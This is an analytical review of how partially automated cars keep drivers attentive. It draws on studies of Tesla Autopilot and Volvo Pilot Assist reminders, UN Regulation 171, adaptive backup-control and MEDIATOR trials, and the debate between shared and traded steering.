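Keeping a hand on the wheel may still help. De Winter and colleagues report that Damböck and colleagues (2013) found drivers in automated cars reacted more slowly to critical events with their hands off the wheel than with their hands on it. This could be simply because hands already on the wheel have less distance to move, even if drivers are equally aware of the road.

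A direct test would randomly assign drivers to use the same automation with or without reminders until the novelty had worn off. Researchers would then compare how the two groups answered questions about the traffic and responded to a failure that came without warning.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a driver with so little to do can supervise reliably. De Winter and colleagues quote Farber (1999), who called the idea "simply preposterous". Others argue that the driver is vital to the system and should have an active role. Drivers may not want the job. Omae and colleagues drove 30 people in an automated car, and 23 said they would not want to use one if they had to supervise it. If the underlying problem is tedium, a reminder can interrupt the driver's distraction but doesn't make supervision more engaging.

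### A month with Autopilot

Mueller and colleagues lent Tesla Model 3s to 14 people, 12 of them men, who had never used partial automation. After about an hour and a half of training, the participants drove the cars as their own for a month. Cameras recorded each driver's face and hands, and the researchers analysed every attention reminder along with the ten seconds before and after it.

The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 reminder sequences, or about one every three miles. Only 72 went beyond the first stage. The others lasted about three seconds on average, and drivers usually ended them by nudging the wheel.

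| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Estimated length of a first-stage reminder | 3.45 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Driver had a hand on the wheel when the reminder began | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Escalated warnings became 64% less common, while first-stage reminders became 26% more common. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how long they could disengage before the warnings escalated, and replaced long lapses with shorter, more frequent ones.

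The 26% increase probably understates how much the drivers' behaviour changed. Multiplying the weekly rates by the share of reminders that began with no hand on the wheel gives about 50 hands-off reminders per 1,000 miles in week 1 and about 190 in week 4. The calculation is rough because some of the video was unusable, but it suggests that hands-off reminders more than tripled while false alarms about hands became less common.

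The drivers also did not clearly get faster at returning their hands to the wheel, taking an estimated 2.77 seconds in week 1 and 2.81 seconds in week 4. The reminders did get shorter, perhaps because drivers learned what would end them. By week 4, drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder stopped.

In sequences that ended at the first stage, the reminder itself drew drivers' eyes away from the road for a few seconds, to the central screen where the car displayed the message. Drivers looked at the road and mirrors 77% of the time before the reminder, 56% during it and 74% afterwards. They looked at the road no more afterwards than before, and non-driving activities fell only from 26% of the time to 23%.

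In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), IIHS president David Harkey says that people who learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do that. The result may not apply to systems that monitor the eyes, as Autopilot has done since 2021, because drivers can't meet their requirements by moving the wheel. But drivers could also learn the timing of gaze-based reminders.

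### Are short lapses safer than long ones?

Shorter lapses let drivers notice a hazard sooner, even when the total time spent looking away is the same. Suppose one driver looks away for 30 seconds straight in every minute, and another looks away ten times for three seconds each. If a hazard appears at a random moment, each driver has a 50% chance of looking away at the time. A driver who is looking away will look up after 15 seconds on average in the first case and 1.5 seconds in the second. At 108 km/h, the car travels 450 metres in 15 seconds and 45 metres in 1.5 seconds.

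But drivers need time to regain awareness after they look up. In the experiment by Lu, Coster and de Winter, people had to watch for 7 to 12 seconds before they could place the surrounding cars about as well as they ever would. A driver who looks up for only three seconds at a time may never build a complete picture of the traffic. IIHS similarly says that very frequent lapses eventually leave periods of engagement too short to be of much value.

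Around first-stage reminders, the Autopilot drivers were inattentive for more of the time, not just in shorter stretches. Between week 1 and week 4, the share of that time they spent on non-driving activities rose by nine percentage points, as did the share they spent looking away from both the road and the screen. Mueller and colleagues did not analyse attention over whole trips, so the study can't show whether total inattention rose by as much. Still, a fall in escalated warnings is a poor measure of success by itself, although a manufacturer could easily present it as one.

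### Do lockouts deter misuse?

Four of the 14 drivers reached the final stage a total of 16 times, and one of them accounted for 12. The number of lockouts fell each week, from nine to four, then two, then one. Mueller and colleagues see this as evidence that slowing the car and withdrawing the system deters excessive misuse.

This is plausible, because a driver who loses automatic steering for the rest of a long journey has a reason to respond sooner next time. But the decline comes mostly from one driver, who may have got better at noticing the warnings. The study had no comparison group of drivers whose cars lacked the lockout, so its results can't separate the effect of deterrence from that of practice.

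Some drivers also seem not to have understood the penalty. In five of the 16 trips, the driver tried to turn Autopilot back on, twice within two seconds of losing it. These drivers may have missed the message or not realized that Autopilot was unavailable until the next drive.

Even so, lockouts can matter a great deal for the few drivers who trigger them, because ordinary reminders don't work for everyone. These drivers knew that cameras were recording them, and one still ignored the warnings long enough for the car to intervene on 12 trips.

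### Stronger reminders in Volvos

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also studied 29 people who drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. During the three-year project, Volvo updated the automatic steering and later the attention reminders, so the researchers could compare three groups of drivers.

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* covers groups of ten, ten and nine drivers. Both groups that drove before the reminder update became more distracted with Pilot Assist in the second half of the month. The group that drove after the update did not, but only because its members were already highly distracted in the first half. IIHS reports that while the system was on, they spent more than 30% of their time on activities such as eating, grooming or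 using electronics.

The updated reminders did not eliminate distraction, but the comparison can't show whether they reduced it, because the researchers changed their recruitment for the last group and enrolled only people who drove a lot on highways. These drivers might have been even more distracted with the old reminders. Ian Reagan, who led the study, said the team could not attribute the differences between the groups to the software.

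After a month, drivers in an earlier Volvo study were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist as when driving manually, Reagan says in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. The ratio is so high partly because people rarely take both hands off the wheel when they have to steer. The more useful result is that signs of disengagement more than doubled over the month, even though the car reminded drivers to hold the wheel.

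The Volvo and Autopilot studies show that drivers adapt to reminders within weeks, so a trial that lasts an afternoon will probably overstate how well reminders work. The studies don't show that reminders are useless, because all the cars had them and distraction might have increased further without them.

### What UN Regulation 171 requires

UN Regulation 171 sets minimum requirements for approving Level 2 systems, and its original version came into force in September 2024. The car must monitor both the driver's hands and their eyes. If the driver looks away at speeds above 10 km/h, the regulation sets the latest time for each response:

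| Required response | Latest time after the driver looks away | Distance travelled at 108 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Request to look at the road | 5 seconds | 150 metres |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 240 metres |
| Instruction to take direct control | 13 seconds | 390 metres |
| Start of the procedure for an unresponsive driver, normally ending in a stop | 18 seconds | 540 metres |

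A manufacturer may warn sooner or skip stages. Under a separate limit, the car must ask the driver to hold the wheel after five seconds without hands on it, or after up to ten if it can confirm that the driver has not looked away. If a drive includes more than one stop procedure, the car must lock the driver out of the system until the next start.

These limits are better at catching a driver who has stopped supervising than one who looks away at the wrong moment. In the motorway example, where a stopped vehicle is revealed 150 metres ahead, a driver who looked away just as the van changed lanes could reach the vehicle before the first reminder was due. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, cites evidence for a shorter limit in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*. In a 2006 study of everyday driving, glances away of more than two seconds at least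 doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. But those drivers were steering for themselves, and a two-second limit would produce many more reminders, including unnecessary ones.

The regulation also has to define when a driver is attentive again. A 200-millisecond look at a relevant part of the scene can be enough if that is long enough for the situation, but it is far too short to understand unfamiliar traffic. Manufacturers must also have a way to deal with drivers who repeatedly look away briefly, such as requiring a longer look back at the road or giving an immediate reminder.

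Glances at the dashboard do not count as attention under the original text, even if the driver is checking whether the automation is on. A 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, includes a three-second limit on dashboard glances, which suggests that shorter ones could count.

### Rules that allow more automation

Regulators have been letting Level 2 cars do more while tightening driver monitoring. Earlier amendments, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs (2024), allowed cars to start some manoeuvres themselves and to skip requests to hold the wheel. Regulators adopted a further set, the 02 series, in June 2026, and it applies to more kinds of road, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*.

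Under the new rules described in ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), a car may overtake without asking the driver for confirmation, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on the wheel elsewhere. When drivers can let go, the car can no longer use their hands to check on them and has to rely on their eyes. ETSC objects that a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. ETSC campaigns for stricter rules, but UNECE's own text accepts the same limitation.

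Little safety evidence accompanied the changes discussed in Geneva. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), China's representative asked in January whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and whether anyone had done evaluations or surveys. Norway's representative asked a similar question. The chair of the task force replied that the amendments added new uses and were not meant to correct safety problems. That explains why the regulators were changing the rules, but it doesn't answer the question about the earlier versions' safety. The chair of the wider working party invited all delegations to supply safety data.

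The amendments may produce better data because they require manufacturers to report serious incidents to the authorities and regularly submit figures on how the systems operate. Norway welcomed the improved driver monitoring but worried that the new features would bring Level 2 systems too close to automated driving. The amendments are still changing, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* lists further amendments that the working party sent for a vote in November 2026.

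### Distraction warnings and safety ratings

Shu (2026), in *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars*, reported in July that all new cars sold in the European Union must have an advanced driver distraction warning, which alerts drivers when they have looked away from the driving task for too long. Unlike Regulation 171, this requirement applies whether or not the car has partial automation, so it also covers people who are driving manually.

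Countries outside the EU can now adopt similar rules. In 2026 the UN's vehicle regulation forum voted 35 to none for a regulation based on the EU text, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*. It approved a companion regulation on drowsiness by the same margin, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*. Drowsiness needs its own test because a tired driver may keep facing the road.

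Safety ratings work differently, since a manufacturer can sell a car that scores badly. Euro NCAP's draft for its 2026 ratings covers distracted, impaired and unresponsive drivers. Besides reminders, it includes changes in how the car's other safety systems behave. An earlier collision warning could help a driver who stays inattentive, so a car could earn its rating and prevent crashes without improving the driver's awareness.

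In the United States, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 Level 2 systems in 2024 to encourage better design. Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024) reported poor results for Tesla and several competitors. The ratings assess whether a car has the recommended safeguards, not how much its drivers know about the traffic. Mueller and colleagues noted in the same year that official American guidance on designing such systems was almost a decade old, although the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was collecting new data.

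### What crash reports can show

American regulators have better access to crash information than European ones. ETSC says manufacturers in the United States must report crashes involving these systems to NHTSA, which can investigate and order recalls, whereas the EU has no central agency for this. According to ETSC's *UN working party cautious on driving features that blur the lines*, NHTSA has also investigated BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system. The case matters because hands-free systems have to rely on monitoring the driver's eyes.

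Crash reports can identify failures that an experiment would never produce, but they can't easily show whether monitoring works. Claims Journal reported in March 2024 that federal regulators were investigating nearly 1,000 accidents in which Autopilot was in use. We can't tell from that number how many accidents there would have been without reminders, or in how many the driver was looking at the road.

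Tesla's claim that its cars are about five times safer with Autopilot on than without it doesn't account for road type. Drivers use such systems mostly on motorways, which have the lowest fatal crash rates of any road, so Autopilot would look safer even if it made no difference. To isolate the effect of monitoring, researchers would have to compare similar cars on similar roads before and after a change to the reminders, and know how far people drove with the automation on.

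## Does shifting control between car and driver work?

A warning may make the driver look up, but it doesn't change how much of the driving the car does. Researchers have tried three ways of changing that. In the first, the car drives most of the time and hands back control now and then, so that the driver has to pay attention again. In the second, car and driver steer together, and the driver feels the car's guidance as forces in the wheel. In the third, the person drives and the car takes over only while they are distracted.

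The first and third designs can respond to the same behaviour in opposite ways. If a driver looks at a phone for four seconds, a car designed to re-engage drivers gives them the steering, while a car designed as a backup takes it away. Most experiments on these designs infer awareness from where drivers look or how well they drive, and few ask them what they know about the traffic.

### Handing control back

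In a 2014 simulator experiment, Merat and colleagues compared two ways of returning control to the driver: at fixed, predictable times, or when the driver had looked away from the road for too long. People controlled the car better when the handover was predictable, according to *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019).

This result is awkward for adaptive automation, because people drove better when the timing of the handover didn't depend on their state. A likely reason is that drivers who know when the handover is coming can look up beforehand, whereas the gaze trigger hands over control when they are looking elsewhere. But better steering doesn't show which drivers knew more about the traffic.

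Handovers can also be too frequent. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) switched people between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds in a laboratory task. People performed better with shorter cycles but had to work harder, and the researchers concluded that very short spells of automation disrupt people who have several tasks to do.

Janssen (2016) compared returning control to the driver with the opposite arrangement, in which automation backs up the driver. In a simulator, drivers with the backup kept their lane better and found the system more acceptable. Lane-keeping is again a proxy for awareness, but a car that corrects the steering will improve lane-keeping regardless of what the driver has noticed.

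### Automation that steps in for a distracted driver

Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today’s Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, compared backup control with supervised automation and manual driving. They randomly assigned 91 students to seven conditions and analysed results from 89. Two groups supervised Level 2 automation, one with a hand on the wheel and one with hands off. Four groups drove with some form of backup, and one drove manually. Everyone also did a memory task on a laptop to one side, reporting numbers that had just disappeared from its screen. The researchers told participants to do both tasks as well as they could, without saying which mattered more.

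Each drive lasted about 2 minutes 45 seconds. A fallen tree appeared after about one minute, leaving roughly five seconds to respond at the automation's speed of 70 km/h. A stalled motorcycle appeared after about two minutes, leaving roughly two seconds. The automation gave no warning and drove straight at both.

The backup had two kinds of trigger. With the *eyes-only* trigger, the car took over whenever the driver had looked away from the driving screen for a set time. It steered to the middle of the lane and gradually slowed down, then returned control once the driver had looked back for long enough. With the *eyes-plus-context* trigger, the car took over only if the driver was looking away and the car was about to leave the road or hit something. It checked about 20 metres ahead for the edge of the road and 100 metres ahead for obstacles. If a driver was working on the laptop on an empty,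 straight road, the car would take over only with the eyes-only trigger.

Cabrall and colleagues also varied whether drivers could see what the backup was doing. In the visible versions, a message on the dashboard showed whether the driver or the car was in control. In the hidden versions, there was no message, and participants believed they were driving an ordinary car.

| Condition | Drivers | Fallen tree | Motorcycle |
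|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising, hands off the wheel | 13 | 10 did not respond | 2 did not respond |
| Supervising, hand on the wheel | 13 | 2 did not respond | 2 did not respond |
| Eyes-only backup, visible | 13 | 4 hit it | 2 hit it |
| Eyes-only backup, hidden | 13 | 6 hit it | None hit it |
| Eyes-plus-context backup, visible | 12 | 11 hit it | 6 hit it |
| Eyes-plus-context backup, hidden | 13 | 9 hit it | 7 hit it |
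| Manual driving | 12 | None hit it | None hit it |

The other results are averages. Distraction is the share of the drive during which the eye tracker classed the driver as looking away. The satisfaction scores for the backups come only from the visible versions.

| Condition | Time distracted | Time under automation | Satisfaction, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising, hands off the wheel | 76% | Continuous | 5.5 |
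| Supervising, hand on the wheel | 74% | Continuous | 5.9 |
| Eyes-only backup | 52% | 56% | 3.9 |
| Eyes-plus-context backup | 56% | 17% | 6.3 |
| Manual driving | 53% | None | Not applicable |

The case against having drivers supervise the car is fairly clear. Supervising drivers were told to watch for errors but spent about three-quarters of the drive looking away, and most of those with their hands off the wheel did nothing about the tree. Keeping a hand on the wheel hardly changed where people looked, but far more of those who did so responded to the tree. Cabrall and colleagues suggest that keeping a hand on the wheel reminds people that steering is their job. They also note that some of the hands-off group may have been unsure whether they were allowed to intervene.

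The case for the backup is weaker than Cabrall and colleagues suggest. They compare a 31% rate of non-response among supervisors (16 of 52 encounters) with 3% among drivers with a backup (3 of 102). The first figure comes from steering and brake recordings, while the second counts only people who hit an obstacle and who, in the experimenter's judgement, had not noticed it or had not tried to avoid it. Drivers with a backup hit the obstacles in 45 of those 102 encounters, whereas manual drivers with the same laptop task hit none in 24.

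The researchers attribute most of these collisions to the system. In 19, the driver was trying to avoid the obstacle but couldn't get control back from the automation, and in 18 the system malfunctioned. In another five, they could not tell what the driver knew. The driver was looking at the driving screen at the moment of contact in 33 of the 45 collisions, and the automation was still in control in 30, so the main problem was returning control to drivers who had already looked up.

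A timing fault made this worse. The researchers had halved the eye tracker's frame rate to deal with lag but forgot to update the software that counted frames, which doubled the time limits. The car took over after three seconds of looking away instead of 1.5, and returned control after four seconds of looking back instead of two. Drivers had only about two seconds to react to the motorcycle, so one who looked up as it appeared could easily reach it before the car let them steer. Cabrall and colleagues advise readers to trust only the order of the conditions, not the numbers. So the 45 collisions are a poor estimate of how often a working version would crash, though even the intended two-second wait would have been long.

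The eyes-plus-context trigger seems to have solved the annoyance problem. The car took over much less, drivers got further along the route (2,471 metres against 1,937), and they liked the system more. Cabrall and colleagues say that this did not reduce safety, because drivers spent about as little time off the road as with the eyes-only trigger. But drivers with the eyes-plus-context trigger hit obstacles in 33 of 50 encounters, compared with 12 of 52 with the eyes-only trigger. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because at 70 km/h the motorcycle would have been about 2.3 kilometres into the drive, and many of the slower eyes-only cars may never have reached it. However, the difference was just as clear at the tree, which came much earlier.

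Even the benefit for lane-keeping is uncertain. Drivers with a backup spent 4% of the time off the road, compared with 7% for manual drivers. The paper reports this difference as significant, but its table gives a p value of .068.

Hiding the backup made no detectable difference to distraction or collisions. The argument for hiding it is that drivers can't come to rely on a backup they don't know about. The drives were too short to test this, because in under three minutes nobody had time to learn to rely on the visible version either. A drawback of hiding the backup is that a driver whose wheel has stopped responding won't know why.

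These findings all come from groups of 12 or 13 students using a desktop simulator with a gaming wheel. People described its handling as "slippery". The researchers inferred drivers' attention from their gaze, and their awareness of the obstacles from the experimenter's notes. They never asked drivers about the surrounding traffic.

### Letting the fitter one drive

The EU-funded MEDIATOR project spent four years developing a broader system, which estimates how fit the driver and the automation each are to drive, then proposes or makes a change of control. Its largest road trial, described in *Results of the on-road studies* (Fiorentino, Ahlström and colleagues, 2023), involved 50 people in Sweden. A professional driver did all the real driving from the right-hand seat, while the participant sat on the left behind a dummy wheel and pedals. The car simulated manual driving, two modes much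 like Levels 2 and 3, and one in which the driver could sleep.

Participants made the trip once with the full Mediator system and once with a plainer set of icons and sounds. The Mediator version showed how long the current mode would last, warned distracted drivers and offered to take over. Both trips included the same modes, so the trial tested prompts and displays more than it tested adaptive automation against fixed automation.

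During about seven minutes in the Level 2-like mode, the median driver was distracted for 0.67% of the time with Mediator and 1.12% with the plainer version, a difference of about two seconds. The median driver's longest lapse was also shorter, at 1.0 second instead of 1.8. These results are based only on where 27 people looked. Nearly all of them received distraction warnings during this period, and the car's share of the driving did not change, so the improvement is weak evidence about the effect of shifting control.

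When automation became available, the experimenter had to prompt participants to switch to it seven times with Mediator and 22 times with the plainer version, among 44 people. When Mediator offered to take over because the driver was distracted, the experimenter had to step in 24 times among 42 people, compared with 29 times when there was no offer. People said they would use automation more if a car offered it when they were distracted, but most didn't take up the offer, perhaps because they hadn't noticed it. Some also mistook such offers for warnings. A backup for distracted drivers may therefore have to take over without waiting for an answer, as Cabrall's did.

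Fiorentino and colleagues tested one part of awareness directly. They asked 45 participants which tasks they were responsible for in each mode and what else they were allowed to do, but nothing about other vehicles. Mediator users were more likely to feel that they always knew how long they had until their responsibilities changed, but they did no better on the questions than the other group. Both groups made more mistakes about the two most automated modes.

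In another Swedish trial, seven professional drivers each took a car with real automation around an hour-long route ten times. They liked the system overall, but its distraction warnings were too sensitive. Fiorentino and colleagues call the study exploratory.

Other MEDIATOR researchers tried giving the driver something to do instead of changing who was driving. In *Results of the MEDIATOR driving simulator evaluation studies*, Borowsky, Schwarz-Chassidim and colleagues report that people who played a spoken and visual trivia game in the Level 2-like mode maintained their situation awareness better than people who didn't. Physiological measures and questionnaires showed no difference in fatigue. Another of the project's reports, *Behavioural markers for degraded human performance*, found that drivers tired faster at Level 2 than when driving manually, and that those who played a memory game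 felt less sleepy. But Level 2 drivers looked at hazards less often than manual drivers whether or not they played, which the report treats as a possible sign of poorer awareness.

Recent papers set more ambitious goals for adaptive automation. *DEV* (2025) proposes a closed loop in which the automation uses information on the driver, the vehicle and the surroundings to adapt to risk. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025) argues that adaptive automation should keep drivers involved enough to avoid both overreliance and underuse, and should give them time to regain awareness before they take over. The paper's experiment examined when distracted drivers choose to use adaptive cruise control, so it doesn't test this argument. *When Context Dominates* (2026) describes growing interest in takeover requests that adapt to the situation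 and direct the driver's attention to what matters most on the road. Such requests could help in the seconds after they are issued, but they don't change the long period of supervision beforehand.

### Sharing the steering

In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) wrote up a debate they had staged for students over ten years. In traded control, the person and the automation do the same task at different times, whereas in shared control they do it together, so neither has to hand it over. The debate focused on *haptic* shared control, in which a motor applies a gentle turning force to the steering wheel and the driver can follow it or push against it.

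Abbink argues that the driver and the car should share control, because a driver who feels what the automation is doing should notice sooner when it goes wrong and can correct it without switching it off. The driver also never stops steering, so never has to return to the task. The most striking evidence comes from Flemisch and colleagues' experiment, in which the automation failed just before a curve. Drivers who had been sharing the steering stayed in their lane, unlike those who had let the car steer.

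De Winter, who also led the 2014 meta-analysis, replies that a complete failure at the worst possible moment is rare, and that sharing control achieves little the rest of the time. On a narrow simulated road, Melman and colleagues (2017) found that drivers strayed an average of 8.7 centimetres from the centre of the lane when steering alone and 7.4 centimetres with haptic help. They also drove faster with the help, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7, which could easily cancel out the 1.3-centimetre gain. Melman and colleagues prevented the speeding by weakening the haptic forces above a certain speed. This is a small example of adaptive automation, since ordinary haptic steering applies the same rule however the driver behaves.

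De Winter's other main evidence is a simulator experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues (2020), in which the car had to swerve round a pedestrian. Sometimes the automation worked, sometimes it did nothing and sometimes it steered into oncoming traffic. If it worked in 99% of emergencies and did the worst possible thing in the other 1%, de Winter calculates that 1,000 emergencies would lead to these numbers of collisions:

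| Who steers | Collisions per 1,000 emergencies |
|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Shared, with strong forces | 55 |
| Shared, with weak forces | 228 |

When the automation is right, a person who resists it or steers badly makes things worse. De Winter adds that automation alone would still do better if it were right only 75% of the time. However, the calculation starts once an emergency has begun, so it leaves out emergencies that the automation causes on an ordinary stretch of road, such as the curve in Flemisch's experiment. These are the emergencies for which a Level 2 car needs an attentive driver.

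The two sides are also partly talking about different systems. De Winter counts automatic emergency braking as a success for traded control. Abbink objects that it works only at the last moment, and that nobody presses the accelerator and trusts the brakes to save them. The objection seems right to the extent that emergency braking needs no supervision, so its success supports the backup design, in which the car intervenes briefly and the person does the rest of the driving, but not having people supervise automatic steering.

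Petermeijer, the third author, thinks the choice between trading and sharing control depends on how complicated the surroundings are. Trading suits a motorway where the car can give plenty of notice and stop safely by itself. Sharing suits places where the automation is useful but its limits are hard to predict. A test-track study by Petermeijer and colleagues (2022) compared the two using the same steering software, which took the car uncomfortably close to a parked vehicle. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off. Those sharing control could steer further from the vehicle and keep the automation on. They had to steer against the wheel's resistance to do so, but still preferred sharing.

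Petermeijer's account is sensible, but it rests on a graph that the authors describe as hypothetical, and they found only a few experiments that directly compared sharing control with trading it. The steering results also concern lane position and crashes, from which awareness can at best be inferred. Petermeijer concedes there is little evidence that steering by feel keeps drivers' attention on the road. After months of use, a driver could hold the wheel while thinking about something else.

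### Should drivers supervise at all?

All this effort to keep supervisors attentive may be misplaced if people are simply bad at supervising. Cabrall and colleagues' 2019 survey sorts the possible responses into six areas:

1. Don't ask people to supervise automation.
2. Ask them to do less of it, by limiting how long the automation runs or what it does.
3. Change how the role feels, for example by letting drivers believe they are in charge while automation helps in the background.
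4. Train, select or reward people so that they supervise better.
5. Design the system around how people think, so that they understand what it is doing.
6. Use information about the road and the task, such as which situations the automation handles badly.

Returning control to the driver belongs to the second area, and shared steering and the hidden backup belong to the third. The trigger based on the driver's eyes and the context draws on the sixth.

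Three of the researchers then classified the recommendations in 34 publications on keeping people engaged in supervision. The fifth and sixth areas each appeared in around 70% of the publications or more, and the first in only about 5%. The researchers had searched for work on "keeping" attention or engagement, which would tend to miss anyone who thought this hopeless, so the low figure doesn't mean that experts reject the first area. Only two of the publications were about cars, and the three researchers all chose the same main area for only six of the 34.

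Banks and colleagues (2018) watched videos of people using Tesla's Autopilot on real roads and saw signs of complacency and too much trust. They proposed that a person in a car should have only two possible roles, driving or not driving. The car could help a driver with either steering or speed, but it should not automate more than that until it needs no human backup, which means going straight to Level 4. According to Cabrall and colleagues, Ford and Waymo had already chosen to skip the levels in between.

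The usual reply is that automation still has limits that somebody has to deal with. Abbink points out that test drivers had been catching the failures of many supposedly driverless cars, and that a car that works on wide, dry roads may not work everywhere. De Winter answered in 2022 that Waymo was already running cars without a driver and that Mercedes-Benz was selling a Level 3 system for some motorways. Both are right, but they are describing different roads. Abbink also accepts that trading control is the better choice once a manufacturer takes responsibility while the system is on, so they disagree mostly about Level 2.

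A car that needs a person could have that person drive rather than supervise, with automation ready to correct lapses. This would meet both Banks's and Abbink's objections, and Cabrall and colleagues were trying to build such a system. But the roles can easily reverse. In their eyes-only version, the automation meant as a backup drove more than half the time when the driver had a distracting enough task.

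### Returning control to someone who isn't fit to take it

Any system that shifts control between car and driver will sometimes give it to the wrong one. The risk is greatest when the car hands over because the driver has stopped paying attention. A driver who has looked away for several seconds may not know that the road is about to bend, and one who is falling asleep may need far longer to take over than the handover allows. A little manual driving might help both, but they could crash in the first few seconds.

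The Swedish MEDIATOR trial shows how hard it is to make a sleepy driver fit to drive. Participants, some of whom were short of sleep when they set out, rated their sleepiness from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). Before the car left the mode in which they could sleep, it sounded an alert for anyone at 7 or above. Ratings fell afterwards by an average of only 0.57 points, and by 0.26 among shift workers. An average drop would leave someone at 8 still above the threshold. Sleepiness had also begun to fall before the alert, as the car approached a city and traffic got denser, so the alert may not account for the whole drop. The alert sounded in only 16 of the 86 drives analysed.

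Fiorentino and colleagues conclude that the alert helped somewhat with tiredness caused by a monotonous drive but not with tiredness caused by lack of sleep. A few minutes of steering may make a bored driver more alert, but handing control to someone who has been awake all night makes the drive more dangerous.

Returning control to distracted drivers should be easier, since they only have to look up, but the car also has to detect when they have looked for long enough. If it hands over after a brief glance, the driver may not have seen the obstacle, but if it waits, as in Cabrall's experiment, a driver who has seen it can't steer round it. A single time limit can't solve both problems. One option is to require a longer glance but let a firm movement of the wheel or brake override the timer, although a startled driver could still jerk the wheel for no good reason.

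Giving drivers more control over the timing may help when nothing is urgent. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton (2017) in which people took over better at their own pace than when the system set the pace. For this to work, the car must be able to keep driving until the driver is ready. MEDIATOR similarly aimed to check before each transfer whether the driver first needed help to become fit to drive. If the help doesn't work, the car has to keep driving or stop somewhere safe, and a Level 2 car that has just met something it can't handle may be unable to do either.
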